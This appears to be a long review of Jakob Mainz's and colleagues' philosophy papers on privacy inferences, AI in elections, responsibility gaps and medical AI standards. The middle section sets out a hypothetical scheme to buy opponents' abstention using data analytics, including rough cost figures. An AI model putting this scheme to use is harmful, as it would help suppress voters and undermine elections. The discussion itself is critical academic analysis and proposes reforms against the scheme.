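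Mainz denies that this inference violates her right. We constantly draw such conclusions about each other, as when we guess a quiet person's politics from her outspoken friends, and we do not normally think this violates anyone's rights. He thinks it makes no difference in principle that Facebook does this to many more people, or sometimes more accurately. Facebook may still act wrongly by using what it infers to manipulate voters or spread false news. Facebook also learned who some non-users were by asking its users to import their phone contacts, without asking the people listed. He adds that if that was illegitimate, the principle does not cover what Facebook inferred from this information.

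The example also shows that waivers cannot justify the principle. Mainz often writes as if Tim may infer Jones's politics because Jones, by waiving his right over facts about the truck, also waived it over whatever follows from them. That reasoning cannot explain why Facebook may draw conclusions about someone who waived nothing. To include her case, Mainz needs the stronger claim that the right to privacy does not protect people against inferences from legitimately obtained information.

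### X-rays and Negative Control

Munch denies that stronger claim. He argues in his thesis that privacy rights plausibly restrict what we may infer about others from statistical evidence. Mainz discusses the argument only in a footnote, where he calls Munch's view the symmetry thesis. On this view, there is no good reason to think that learning something by statistical inference differs in terms of privacy from learning the same thing with an X-ray device. If X-raying a safe to read Jones's completed ballot violates his right to privacy, it is then hard to see why calculating his vote just as reliably should be fine.

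Mainz says that a satisfying reply is beyond the scope of his paper, but suggests that the Inference Principle explains why we object to the X-ray and not to the statistics. The statistician starts from information he obtained legitimately. This explanation restates the difference without showing why it should matter so much to Jones, who is equally exposed in both cases. Mainz already accepts part of the symmetry between them. He says in his thesis that Jones loses as much privacy when Tim infers Jones's politics as when Jones tells him, provided the evidence is equally strong.

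The principle also seems to conflict, as Mainz himself suspected, with his claim that losing Negative Control violates the right to privacy. Tim tried to find out how Jones votes and succeeded, so Jones has lost Negative Control. The control account therefore implies that Tim violates Jones's right, while the Inference Principle implies that he does not. Mainz could avoid this conflict by denying that inferring a fact is a way of accessing it, but he agrees that Jones lost privacy, which he thinks requires access.

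Mainz could reply that Jones voluntarily gave up control over his politics when he talked about the truck, while the Facebook non-user did nothing comparable. The simplest fix would be to say that a violation requires both a loss of Negative Control and something illegitimate in how the other person got the information. This would make the two views consistent, but losing Negative Control would no longer be enough for a violation. Mainz hints at this revision when he notes that the inference paper may require changes to some existing theories of the right to privacy.

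### Do people have a duty not to share?

If the non-user has a complaint, it might be against her friends, who supplied the information, rather than against Facebook. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* (2023), Munch and Mainz ask whether people can violate someone else's right to privacy by sharing facts about themselves. In their opening example, Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and posts the news online. His identical twin, Carl, has known for years that he has the same predisposition and has told nobody. Carl is furious, because everyone who knows that they are twins now knows about his predisposition too.

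Munch and Mainz leave open whether Peter wrongs Carl, but argue that even if he does, we should not draw general conclusions from the case. Their main premise comes from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, who argues that a right must not impose duties that depend on facts people have no way of knowing. Otherwise people who act in good faith will keep wronging others by accident, or will give up harmless activities for fear of doing so.

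They give the example of Miles, who tells a friend he is worried because his brother has been behaving oddly. Miles is careful to say nothing about his brother's health, but the friend has been reading medical journals and works out a good deal about it. If the right to privacy forbade sharing anything that might lead to such inferences, Miles would have violated his brother's right, although he, like most of us most of the time, could not have known what his friend would be able to infer.

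Munch and Mainz also argue from fairness. If Miles must answer for whatever listeners infer about his brother, it seems that people should also have to accept whatever listeners infer about them from what they say about themselves. But they cannot foresee those inferences either. Munch and Mainz conclude that people do not generally violate others' rights by sharing facts about themselves, and that people who share a fact waive their right only over that fact, not over what others can infer from it.

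The conclusion about waivers contradicts the 2022 paper, in which Mainz wrote that waiving the right to privacy over some information also waives it over anything inferred from that information. He can give up that claim and keep the Inference Principle if people never had a right against such inferences. Munch and Mainz leave open whether people have this right. They suggest that companies may sometimes have a duty to stop routinely exploiting privacy dependencies, and they note that this fits well with Rumbold and Wilson's view.

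Genetic information is an exception because it is common knowledge that relatives share genes. Peter and his readers know what his post reveals about Carl, and each side knows that the other knows. Munch and Mainz think that few other cases are like this. But the exception could grow as people learn more about data analytics. Mainz wrote in 2022 that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. Munch and Mainz answer that people who knowingly help a company to train an invasive model may act wrongly by contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, but that they do not violate the right to privacy.

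Their other paper on the subject, *The Privacy Dependency Thesis and Self-Defense*, takes up the claim that people sometimes have a duty not to share information about themselves. Its title, as listed on PhilArchive, indicates that it connects this claim with self-defense. The connection matters for whether we accept such a duty, because we normally think that people may use some force to stop others from violating their rights. If Peter's post would violate Carl's right, we would have to ask whether Carl may break into Peter's account to stop him, or even take his phone by force.

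### A right to reasonable inferences

Mainz concludes from the Inference Principle that lawmakers who want the law to track morality should probably not extend privacy and data protection law to inferences from legitimately obtained information. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argue for nearly the opposite. They object that European data protection law mostly governs how companies collect and process personal data, and gives people little control over what companies conclude from it. A company can build a profile from anonymous data or data about other people and apply it to someone who has no say over how the profile was made.

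Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences. Before using these on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences. Wachter and Mittelstadt are not entirely consistent about which inferences are high-risk. In their introduction, an inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or if it is hard to verify and plays a part in an important decision. Later they seem to require both conditions, in which case a company that made Tim's inference out of curiosity would not have to justify it.

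Mainz considers only where the information came from, whereas Wachter and Mittelstadt also consider what the inference is for and whether it is sound. They disagree more about law than about morality. Wachter and Mittelstadt want to prevent discrimination and bad decisions as well as invasions of privacy, and a company can discriminate or decide badly without violating anyone's right to privacy. So even if the Inference Principle is true, it does not follow that the law should leave inferences unregulated.

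One of Mainz's examples supports Wachter and Mittelstadt's case. In his thesis, he describes a black prisoner who would not reoffend but cannot get parole, because the prediction about him relies on how other black prisoners behaved after release. Mainz points out that he would be better off if the authorities inferred more about him in particular. A right like the one Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would let the prisoner ask why other people's records are an acceptable basis for judging him, and challenge the answer. His complaint would be about fairness and accuracy, so Mainz could accept it without giving up the Inference Principle.

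## AI in elections and medicine, 2021 to 2024

An inference about how someone votes can be misused even if it does not violate her right to privacy. In *Big Data Analytics and How to Buy an Election* (2021), Sønderholm, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt describe how a wealthy person could use such inferences to buy an American election, and they think this would be legal. They take no position on how much influence money should have in politics, but they think anyone who finds the possibility disturbing has a pro tanto reason to support reforms that would prevent it.

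### Paying opponents to pick up trash

In their example, K wants candidate R to win. She hires a data analytics company to predict how each voter in the district will vote and how much each would want for a day's work. Once it is too late to sign up for early voting, she offers likely supporters of the rival candidate, D, a contract to collect trash outside their home county while the polls are open. The contract doesn't mention voting, but nobody who fulfills it can vote on Election Day.

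Afterwards K checks who kept the bargain. Every US state has a list showing whether each registered person voted, though not for whom, and campaigns can buy access to it. Abstention is easier to buy than votes, because K can catch someone who sells her abstention and then votes, but not someone who sells her vote and then votes the other way.

Parties paid opponents to stay home long before they had such data. *The Machine Works*, a study of turnout buying, describes how a consultancy advised Mexico's PRI to increase abstention in areas where the opposition was strong. Data analytics would let a campaign choose individual voters instead of areas.

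The scheme depends partly on how well K can predict votes. Sønderholm and colleagues cite tools that do this with more than 90% accuracy for some demographic groups, using only twelve facts. In his thesis, Mainz calls the evidence mixed. Studies of Danish and American Facebook users found that their data predicted their votes, but a German study found no significant correlation between people's digital traces and their votes. He argues that K does not need great accuracy, as long as she pays more of D's supporters than R's.

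A rough calculation supports him. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. To reverse that result, a buyer would have needed 538 more abstentions among Bush's voters than among Al Gore's. If everyone who signed would otherwise have voted, 90% for Bush and 10% for Gore, 673 contracts would have been enough. If the split were 60% to 40%, the buyer would have needed 2,690 contracts, or about $1.3 million at $500 each. Nobody knows the margin in advance, so a real buyer would have to pay for many more, but plenty of people could afford that.

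The legal premise is much weaker. One federal law forbids paying people to register or vote, but does not mention paying them to abstain. Another, section 597 of the criminal code, also forbids paying people to withhold their votes. Sønderholm and colleagues argue that K does not break it, because she pays for trash collection. They compare her contract to that of Susan, an unemployed chef in Houston who has missed the early voting deadlines and takes a job on an oil rig just before the election. Susan can't vote either, and no court would object to her contract. They also point out that anyone may hold a free festival near a polling station, even to raise turnout among one party's supporters.

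But Susan's employer wants a chef and does not care whether she votes, whereas K cares only whether her workers vote. Sønderholm and colleagues say that K would probably not mind if a worker stayed home and collected no trash, and that she would use the voting records to decide whom to sue. That would give a court good evidence that she was paying people to abstain. The festival is also a poor comparison, because its guests can still choose whether to vote. The argument also covers only federal law, while state law governs elections with only state candidates on the ballot.

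*Why Busing Voters to the Polling Station Is Paying People to Vote*, a later paper by Sønderholm and Mainz (2022), gives some reason to doubt Sønderholm and colleagues' assumption that courts generally try to be consistent. It argues that driving voters to the polls amounts to paying them to vote. Federal law forbids such payment, but courts have long allowed the rides, so the paper concludes that either the courts or the law must change. If courts allow something that the wording of the law forbids, they might also forbid something that it seems to allow.

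K also cannot reach people who vote early, as slightly more than 40% of voters did in 2016. In many states her workers could take time off to vote, though nineteen states gave employees no such right in 2020. Sønderholm and colleagues suggest making early voting easier, giving all employees time off to vote, and removing individual voting histories from the public lists. They do not discuss publicity, which may be K's biggest practical problem. She must send her offer to many people who oppose her candidate, and any of them could show it to a journalist. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper.

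### Mary and her landlord

In *Why Ballot Secrecy Still Matters*, Elklit writes that the main purposes of the secret ballot are to protect the privacy of people's political beliefs, discourage coercion and prevent vote buying. Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, argue that AI has made ballot secrecy much less effective at protecting people from retaliation after they vote. They distinguish social ostracism, such as being shunned by neighbors, from social punishment, such as being fired. They largely set vote buying aside, because even a very accurate prediction of someone's vote cannot prove that she voted as she promised.

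Their example is Mary, who rents an apartment in a building for devout Catholics. After a referendum on banning same-sex marriage, her landlord hires a company to find out how his tenants voted. The company confirms from the public lists that Mary voted, runs a model on her data, and reports a 92% chance that she supported same-sex marriage. In one version, the landlord tells the other tenants, who stop speaking to her until she moves out. In another, he tells nobody and evicts her on a pretext. Mainz and colleagues argue that for Mary the result is the same as if she had voted openly, because her neighbors treat 92% as certainty.

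The details of the case weaken the argument, because Mary has expressed her progressive views on online political forums and the company has collected data from her social media profiles. The secret ballot never protected people who made their opinions public. The argument would be stronger if Mary had said nothing about politics and the company had worked out her vote from her car and her shopping.

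On the other hand, an inaccurate model may do more harm than Mainz and colleagues suggest. If a landlord evicts everyone to whom the model gives a 92% chance of having voted a certain way, about eight in every hundred of them will lose their homes over a vote they never cast. The secret ballot would make this worse, because they couldn't prove how they voted.

Mainz and colleagues claim only that AI can infer the votes of a significant subset of people, especially those who fit a stereotype. They cite a model that predicted Facebook users' choices in the 2016 presidential election with 82.5% accuracy. They also cite a simple tool from *The Economist* and YouGov that gives a 97% chance of voting Democratic to a woman who is, among other things, black, an atheist and a Midwestern city dweller. A landlord who knew these facts about her could also guess her vote without AI. Mainz and colleagues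 accept this, but answer that AI is more accurate and can cover millions of strangers.

Recent research on large language models only partly supports their claim. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that such models predicted Brazilians' views on individual policies better than a rule that assumed everyone agreed with their preferred candidate. But *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which uses Czech elections, cites benchmarks in which models simulating survey answers were right about only 30 to 40% of individuals. Such errors can cancel out in estimates for a whole population. They would matter less to K, who only needs to be right more often than not, than to Mary, who suffers from a judgment about her in particular.

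Mainz and colleagues consider the objection that employment and housing laws, not the secret ballot, protect voters from retaliation. They give two good replies, that these laws do not stop neighbors from shunning someone and that landlords can evade them with a pretext. Their third reply, that the laws do not protect people who are neither employees nor tenants, is weaker because such people cannot be fired or evicted.

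If the company obtained Mary's data legitimately, the Inference Principle implies that it did not violate her right to privacy by calculating her vote. Mainz can still condemn what the landlord and the tenants did next. But the principle makes it hard for him to explain why the inference itself should trouble someone who values the secret ballot as a protection of privacy.

AI is not the only threat to ballot secrecy. Springer, in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, describes a security flaw that could let people link published ballot records to individual voters in Georgia and other states, revealing how they voted without any prediction.

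### Why it might be good that nobody is responsible

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (2023), Mainz, Munch and Bjerring argue that there is at least a pro tanto reason to welcome the responsibility gaps that can arise when machines make decisions, because it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing. Many other writers think these gaps are bad and that we should avoid them.

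Mainz and colleagues think we have a reason to prefer automated decisions when nobody is responsible for the system's mistakes, especially where the risk of wrongdoing is high. If a careless judge wrongly keeps a harmless prisoner in jail, the prisoner suffers and the judge has wronged him. If an automated system makes the same mistake and nobody is responsible, the prisoner is no better off, but nobody has wronged him. Other philosophers had already welcomed such responsibility gaps because they can spare people the psychological burden of tragic choices. Mainz and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that burden, since being responsible for a wrong might be bad for the judge even if he never thinks about it again.

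The obvious objection is that victims often want someone to answer for what happened. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses cases like the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which the individuals involved do not seem responsible enough to account for all the harm. This frustrates an understandable desire for someone to apologize or face sanctions. Mainz and colleagues can accept this because they claim only that there is some reason to welcome the gaps. But the gaps benefit people who would otherwise have done wrong, and much of the downside falls on their victims.

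It is also unclear how often the benefit arises. A conscientious judge who makes an honest mistake may not have done anything wrong, in which case automation spares him little. A careless judge could avoid responsibility for wrongdoing by taking more care, which would also help the prisoner. The argument works best for jobs in which even well-meaning people are likely to do wrong eventually, for instance because they are overworked or unknowingly biased.

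### Cheaper and faster, but less accurate

Philosophers have long debated whether AI systems should have to be more transparent than human decision-makers. In their paper on medical AI, Mainz and colleagues ask whether these systems should also have to be more accurate, defining accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct. They argue that hospitals may sometimes use an AI system that is less accurate than the best doctor reasonably available, because it is cheaper or faster. To make their position harder to defend, they consider systems that diagnose deadly diseases without a doctor.

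Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, studied breast cancer screening in Denmark and found that people in clinical practice regarded autonomous AI as ethically acceptable, though many ethicists object to it.

The cost argument is that a hospital can use the money it saves to treat other patients. Mainz and colleagues cite a study which estimated that using AI to screen diabetics in Singapore could save about $15 million a year by 2050. But the study found no loss of accuracy, so it does not show that savings would justify one. A review of research on bone and muscle scans is more relevant, because it found that AI did worse than clinicians in only 3.8% of the studies, and by about 5% on average in those.

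Mainz and colleagues recognize that the savings may go to the wrong people. If a hospital accepts a less accurate test for stomach cancer and spends the money on broken ankles, a few patients may die so that many others recover slightly better. A utilitarian might approve if the total benefit is large enough, but many philosophers deny that any number of small benefits can outweigh a death. Mainz and colleagues do not take sides, but they note that their argument holds on either view when a hospital accepts less accuracy for minor diseases in order to treat serious ones better.

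The savings may also fail to appear. *Why we should not mistake accuracy of medical AI for efficiency* (2023) warns against predicting changes to whole health systems from single studies, because efficiency depends on the knowledge, skills and trust of the people who use the technology. Mainz and colleagues can accept this too, since they claim only that hospitals have a reason to use AI to the extent that it is cost-effective.

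Their argument about speed comes from an earlier paper with Sissel Godtfredsen. They hold that speed can matter more than accuracy if a slow decision does severe harm and unnecessary treatment is acceptable compared with late treatment or none. Their example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that kills roughly 30% of those who get it. They report that each hour of delay raises the risk of death by about 8%, and that the Sepsis Watch system can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it becomes clinically apparent. The usual treatment, antibiotics and fluids, is fairly safe for someone who doesn't need it, although overuse can breed resistant bacteria.

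Their example is slightly inconsistent, because they describe 100 patients who all develop sepsis and then count false alarms among them. In a different example with made-up numbers, a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis. Of those 100, 10% die if treatment starts early, 30% if it starts late and 60% if nobody notices the disease. The AI always finds sepsis early and the doctors always find it late.

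| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases found, out of 100 | 90 | 85 |
| False alarms among the other 900 patients | 20 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 92.5% |
| Expected deaths among cases found | 27 | 8.5 |
| Expected deaths among cases missed | 6 | 9 |
| Total expected deaths | 33 | 17.5 |

The AI makes more mistakes of both kinds and leads to 40 more unnecessary treatments, but about 15 more patients survive. The result depends heavily on how much harm the delay does. If only 12% of the patients whom doctors treat late died, the doctors would lose about 17 patients, slightly fewer than the AI. A hospital might also avoid the choice by letting the AI start treatment and having a doctor review it a few hours later.

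The argument is convincing, but it doesn't really support a lower standard for AI. If a nurse could spot sepsis five hours before a specialist, though less accurately, the same reasoning would favor the nurse. Mainz and colleagues are better understood as applying one standard, the expected benefit to patients, to both humans and machines. Their argument shows that accuracy is a poor substitute for that standard, partly because accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

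AI has also improved so much that hospitals may face this choice less often. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reported that month in "Building Medical Superintelligence" that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47%. When AI is both faster and more accurate, the harder question is whether hospitals may keep relying on doctors alone.

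Mainz was already at Novo Nordisk when the paper on standards came out, but he does not seem to have made public statements about AI governance in that role.

### Explanations and high stakes

An accurate system may still leave patients without an explanation of its decisions. People often say that someone has a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision if the stakes are high, but not otherwise. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Munch, Bjerring and Mainz think the gist of this idea is clear enough but lacks detail, which they try to supply by examining the role of stakes.

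"High stakes" could refer to a decision's effect on the individual or to the type of decision. Being refused a small loan may be a nuisance for one applicant but cause another to lose her home. If the stakes depend on the effect on the individual, only the second applicant has a right to an explanation, and the bank may not know which applicant that is. If they depend on the type of decision, either both applicants have the right or neither does. Small decisions can also add up, as when the same software ranks someone slightly too low for a hundred jobs. Someone might also reject the focus on stakes and hold that institutions owe people reasons out of respect, however little is at stake.

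A right to an explanation is also worth little if nobody can provide a useful one. Many researchers hope to explain opaque systems with "post hoc" methods, such as testing which inputs affected a decision after it has been made. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2025) argues that these methods often have unclear aims, and that their explanations can be useless or even lead doctors to worse decisions. He also thinks researchers have neglected justifications in favour of explanations. Knowing which parts of a scan influenced a diagnosis, for instance, does not tell a doctor whether those parts were good grounds for it. Yet Hatherley also defended post hoc methods with Munch and Bjerring in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). The two positions are compatible if such explanations can help doctors without making an opaque system fully understandable.

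### Trust and reliability

Mainz had earlier criticized Hatherley on a different question, over his argument that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. In Hatherley's view, a patient's trust gives a doctor a moral obligation to do what the patient has entrusted to her, and he doubts that software can stand in such a relationship.

Mainz raises three objections in a short reply, *Medical AI: is trust really the issue?* (2024). The title suggests he thinks the debate is about the wrong thing, and an earlier draft had the blunter title *Who Cares If We Can Trust Medical AI?* If a system reliably gives the right diagnosis, it is not obvious what a patient loses if it is the kind of thing that cannot deserve trust.

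Hatherley could answer that patients can rarely check how reliable a system is, so they have to trust someone. That seems right, but they could trust the hospital that chose the system or the doctor who recommends it. A better answer is that a doctor who betrays a patient's trust owes her something afterwards, such as an apology, while software does not. Victims have the same complaint about responsibility gaps, and it applies even to reliable systems, because they sometimes fail.

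### Predicting what patients would want

Doctors sometimes treat patients who are unconscious or too ill to decide for themselves. They usually ask relatives, who often guess wrong. Some bioethicists propose a patient preference predictor, software that would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient would choose. Critics worry that it would fail to respect the patient's autonomy. Jardas and colleagues defended the idea against several objections of this kind. Mainz found their defense convincing, but in a short response in 2023 he raised another objection, which he calls the objection from higher-order preferences.

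A higher-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone might want a certain treatment but also want that choice to come from her religious convictions rather than from what people of her age and income tend to want. Software could correctly predict the treatment she wants and still violate her wish about how to arrive at it. Mainz claims that this is a pro tanto reason against the predictor, at least as strong as the objections that Jardas and colleagues discuss, but not that it is enough to reject the predictor.

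A defender of the predictor could reply that relatives can ignore such wishes too, and that hospitals could ask people in advance whether they want anyone to use the software. That would help those who answer, but many patients will never have considered the question, and the hospital would have to guess whether they would object to the software. The software might predict this too, but a patient who objects to having statistics decide for her would presumably also object to that prediction.
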